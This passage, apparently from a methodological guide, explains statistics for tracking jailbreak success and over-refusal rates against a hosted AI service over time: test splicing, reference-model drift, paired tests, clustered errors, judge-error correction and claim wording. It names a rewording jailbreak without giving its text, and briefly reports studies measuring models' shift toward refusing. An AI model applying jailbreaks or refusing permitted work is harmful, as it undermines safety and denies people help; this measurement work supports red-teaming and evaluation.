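One overlap at one success rate can't show which assumption is right, but the team can test the assumptions on its reference models. Suppose the old jailbreak succeeds 60% of the time on an easily broken reference model. For the new jailbreak, the additive splice then predicts 67%, the log-odds splice 71% and the ratio splice 90%, and the team can run it to see which prediction is closest. In Costa's comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro, the slope in plain percentages was 1.31, so an additive splice, which assumes a slope of 1, would not have fitted, although a log-odds splice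 did.

The team should choose its splice before it sees December's result. Otherwise it could choose the 18-point fall over the 15-point fall because it looks better. It can still publish the other two figures to show how much the result depends on the splice.

### Subtracting the drift of a reference model

The new test may drift between June and December even if the team changes nothing. The provider of the rewording model might update it, for instance, and make the attacks weaker. A frozen reference model shows this, because its own resistance can't have changed. If $H$ is the hosted system's rate and $R$ the reference model's,

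$$\text{corrected change} = (H_{\text{Dec}} - H_{\text{Jun}}) - (R_{\text{Dec}} - R_{\text{Jun}})$$

Suppose the reference model's rate falls from 30% to 28%. Subtracting that 2-point fall from the hosted system's 9-point fall leaves a corrected fall of 7 points and a corrected December rate of 14%. The same correction on the log-odds scale gives a December rate of 13%. The log-odds estimate for January is 29%, so the fall over the year is about 16 points.

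Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, made this kind of correction for human judges. They studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. They then estimated each month's drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it. For models that people judged often, this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, which would still add up to about 2 points over a year.

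The average model at the end would be expected to score about 78% against the average model at the start, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all models was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Without a correction, the site's overall figures would therefore suggest that AI had not improved.

The subtraction assumes that drift affects the hosted system and the reference model equally on the chosen scale. This assumption fails if the weaker rewording still breaks the reference model but no longer breaks the hosted one. It also fails if the reference model refuses everything, because its rate cannot fall further. Zhang and Yang found that the effect of a new judge version differed in both size and direction between research proposals and code reviews, so drift measured on one kind of answer may not apply to another.

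Using two reference models gives some warning that the correction may be unreliable. If one falls by 2 points and the other rises by 3, the corrected fall is either 7 or 12 points, and the team should report that range instead of an average. The team should also keep the reference models on the same machine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is enough to create a false correction.

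### Comparing two snapshots on the same prompts

When two snapshots are available together, the team can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose attack success falls from 14% on snapshot A to 11% on snapshot B, and the team has sent both the same 780 prompts:

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on A** | 62 (8%) | 47 (6%) |
| **Fails on A** | 23 (3%) | 648 (83%) |

The 710 prompts with the same result on both snapshots say nothing about which is safer. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 70 that changed. If the snapshots were equally safe, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so the test asks whether a split of 47 to 23 is too uneven to be chance:

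$$z = \frac{47-23}{\sqrt{47+23}} \approx 2.9$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. With only a few changed prompts, the team should replace this approximation with the exact probability of the split, calculated as for a series of coin tosses.

To plan the test, let $b$ and $c$ be the shares of prompts expected to change in each direction. The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

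$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

where 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. With 6% and 3%, the answer is about 780 prompts. If the team drew separate prompts for each wave, it would need about 1,900 per wave. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons wherever practicable and calls the gain in precision "free".

The gain disappears if answers flip a lot by chance. If 12% of prompts changed one way and 9% the other, the difference would still be 3 points, but the team would need about 1,800 matched prompts. The team can estimate in advance how often answers flip by running one snapshot twice.

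The 400 harmful core prompts proposed earlier would detect this 3-point fall only about half the time. With a similar amount of flipping, they could reliably detect a fall of about 4 points. *A Calibrated Instrument* used only 35 harmful requests, and the smallest change it could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many requests, so that design would need roughly 480 to 2,100 to reliably detect a 3-point change.

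The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, for example, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues used for RefusalBench, runs from 0% to about 7%.

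### Why ten attempts at one prompt aren't ten prompts

A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests. When Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 five times, 112 attempts changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way. Nearly all of those changes came from the 23 prompts described earlier, but the result is convincing whether we count attempts or prompts. A split of 15 attempts to 5 would also look significant if we counted attempts, but it could come from just four prompts, three changing one way and one the other, and that would not be significant.

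If each prompt gets $k$ attempts and the correlation between attempts at the same prompt is $\rho$, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Suppose a team sends 20 prompts ten times each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.6. The variance of the success rate is then 6.4 times what it would be if all the answers were independent, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 31 independent ones. At a success rate of 14%, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points. Treating all 200 answers as independent would give 2.5.

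Clustering the errors by prompt fixes this. The team averages each snapshot's attempts at each prompt, takes the difference between the two averages, and calculates the standard error from how much those differences vary between prompts. Alternatively, it can use a bootstrap, which redraws prompts at random many times and keeps all the answers to each one together. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does this automatically. Two jailbreaks applied to the same request also belong in one cluster.

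Asking each question several times helps average out the model's randomness. In an illustrative calculation by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With unlimited answers, it would still be about 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions the test includes.

Claims about a group of models, such as one provider's, need intervals clustered by model rather than by prompt. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Clustering by prompt gave an interval of 15 to 30, and clustering by model gave 6 to 78. The wider interval allows for the small number of models behind the estimate.

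### How large the overlap should be

The size of the overlap determines how precisely the team knows the gap between its old and new tests. In June the new jailbreak scored 7 points higher. Suppose it succeeded on 9% of requests where the old one failed, and the old one succeeded on 2% where the new one failed. The standard error of the gap is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.09+0.02-0.07^2}{n}}$$

Each further redesign needs another link, and the errors accumulate. If there are $m$ independent links with the same standard error, the total standard error is $\sqrt{m}$ times that of a single link.

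| Prompts in each overlap | Error of one link | Error after four links |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 400 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 730 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 3,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

With 730 prompts per overlap, a comparison across four redesigns has a 95% margin of about 4.7 points from linking alone. As with school tests, enlarging the later waves doesn't reduce this margin. If the links all share the same mistake, their errors add up in full, and the standard error is 4.8 points instead of 2.4. Linking error doesn't affect comparisons between waves that fall between the same two consecutive breaks, which is a good reason to redesign a test rarely and change several things at once.

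These figures apply to an additive splice. A ratio splice can magnify the error, and here a 1-point mistake in June's 21% would move the January estimate by 1.4 points.

Adding prompts also can't correct for an unusual week. If the true gap between the tests varies from wave to wave with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an overlap of 730 prompts in one wave has a total error of about 1.9 points. Repeating the overlap in three monthly waves reduces the error to about 1.5 points. For a test the team expects to use for years, three waves of about 700 prompts are a sensible target.

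To estimate the error in the whole trend, the team can resample its prompts at random and repeat the full calculation, including the splice and the reference correction.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once people have labelled a sample of answers, the team can estimate the judge's miss and false-alarm rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then recover the true rate by reversing the judge-error formula:

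$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Correcting for a judge with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate changes June's 21% to 18.8% and December's 12% to 8.2%, so the fall grows from 9 points to 10.6. A judge with constant error rates therefore shows the correct direction of a change but understates its size.

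The correction makes the estimate less certain because the human sample is limited. If the team tests 400 requests in December and people label 200 answers, 150 of them harmless, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points for the raw rate to 2.7 for the corrected one. Almost all the added uncertainty about the judge comes from its false-alarm rate, so when successful attacks are rare, the team should mostly label harmless answers.

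Correcting two models' results with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the results uncorrected. In the earlier example, where a frozen judge misclassified some of a new model's outputs, the true rate stayed at 10% while the observed rate fell from 13.5% to 9.8%. Correcting both results with the judge's error rates on the old model gives a larger fall, from 10% to 5.6%, while using its error rates on each model gives 10% both times.

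Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Applying one shared correction to both models made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately with the same method gave an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

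A different method did better, getting the direction right but overstating Gemma's lead. It starts from the human-labelled average for each model and refines it with the judge's scores on the remaining answers, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or differ a lot between models.

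### Testing many categories every month

False alarms build up across categories just as they do when a detector repeats its test. If the team reports attack success and over-refusal in ten categories, it runs 20 tests a month. Even if nothing changes, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month and should expect 12 false alarms a year.

Holm's correction limits this risk. The team sorts the month's p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of refusals in English and five Indian languages, applied it to 24 tests on harmful prompts and separately to 24 on harmless ones. The correction has to cover every test the team ran, including those left unreported.

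This makes real changes harder to detect. The first threshold, 0.0025, requires about 1.9 times as many prompts as a single test at the 5% level. Pooling all the categories into one figure avoids the need for extra prompts but can hide a change in one category. When Li simulated a mild decline in one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

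A good compromise is to name two main measures in advance, overall attack success and overall over-refusal, and test them at a stricter significance level because the tests are repeated every month. The team then treats category results as leads. If a category passes Holm's correction, the team repeats its test with fresh prompts before announcing a change.

### When there was no overlap

Suppose the team had switched jailbreaks after June without ever running both on the same system. If it kept the old jailbreak, it can still link the two tests by running the old one on December's system. This measures the gap between the tests in December, which may differ from the gap in June, but it is far better than no link.

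If the old test is gone, the team should publish two separate segments with a marked break and no line joining them. On the old test, the attack success rate fell from 20% to 14% between January and June. On the new test, it starts at 12% in December. The team can't say whether attacks became more or less successful after June, and three waves are far too few for a state-space model to estimate the gap.

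The team can put bounds on the change if it has a reason for them. Suppose its experience with other models suggests that scores on the new test are between 0 and 10 points higher than on the old one. December's 12% would then be between 2% and 12% on the old scale, a fall of 2 to 12 points since June. If scores on the new test might also be up to 5 points lower, the range is from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 3, so the direction of the change is unknown. The team should publish the assumption next to the range and widen both ends for sampling error.

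### How to word the claim

A strong claim needs an adequate overlap, stable reference models or a small correction on which they agree, and human checks of the judge on each snapshot. Suppose the team has all of these, and its 95% interval for the fall of 16 points runs from 10 to 22. It could write:

> Between January and December, the success rate of our rewording jailbreak against this service fell about 16 percentage points, from an estimated 29% to 13% (95% interval for the fall: 10 to 22 points). We introduced this jailbreak in June and estimated January's figure by running it alongside the old jailbreak. We chose the method before collecting December's data. The result covers one type of attack and doesn't show whether the model or its filters changed.

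If the reference models disagree or the overlap was small, a qualified claim is more appropriate:

> Attack success probably fell between January and December. We can't say precisely by how much, because our two reference models give different estimates of how far the test itself drifted. The estimated fall is 14 points using one and 19 using the other, before accounting for sampling error.

Without an overlap, "attack success fell from 20% to 12% this year" is unsupported, and so is "the model became safer". The team can write this instead:

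> On our old test, attack success fell from 20% in January to 14% in June. Our new test gave 12% in December. We never ran both tests on the same system, so we don't know whether attack success rose or fell after June.
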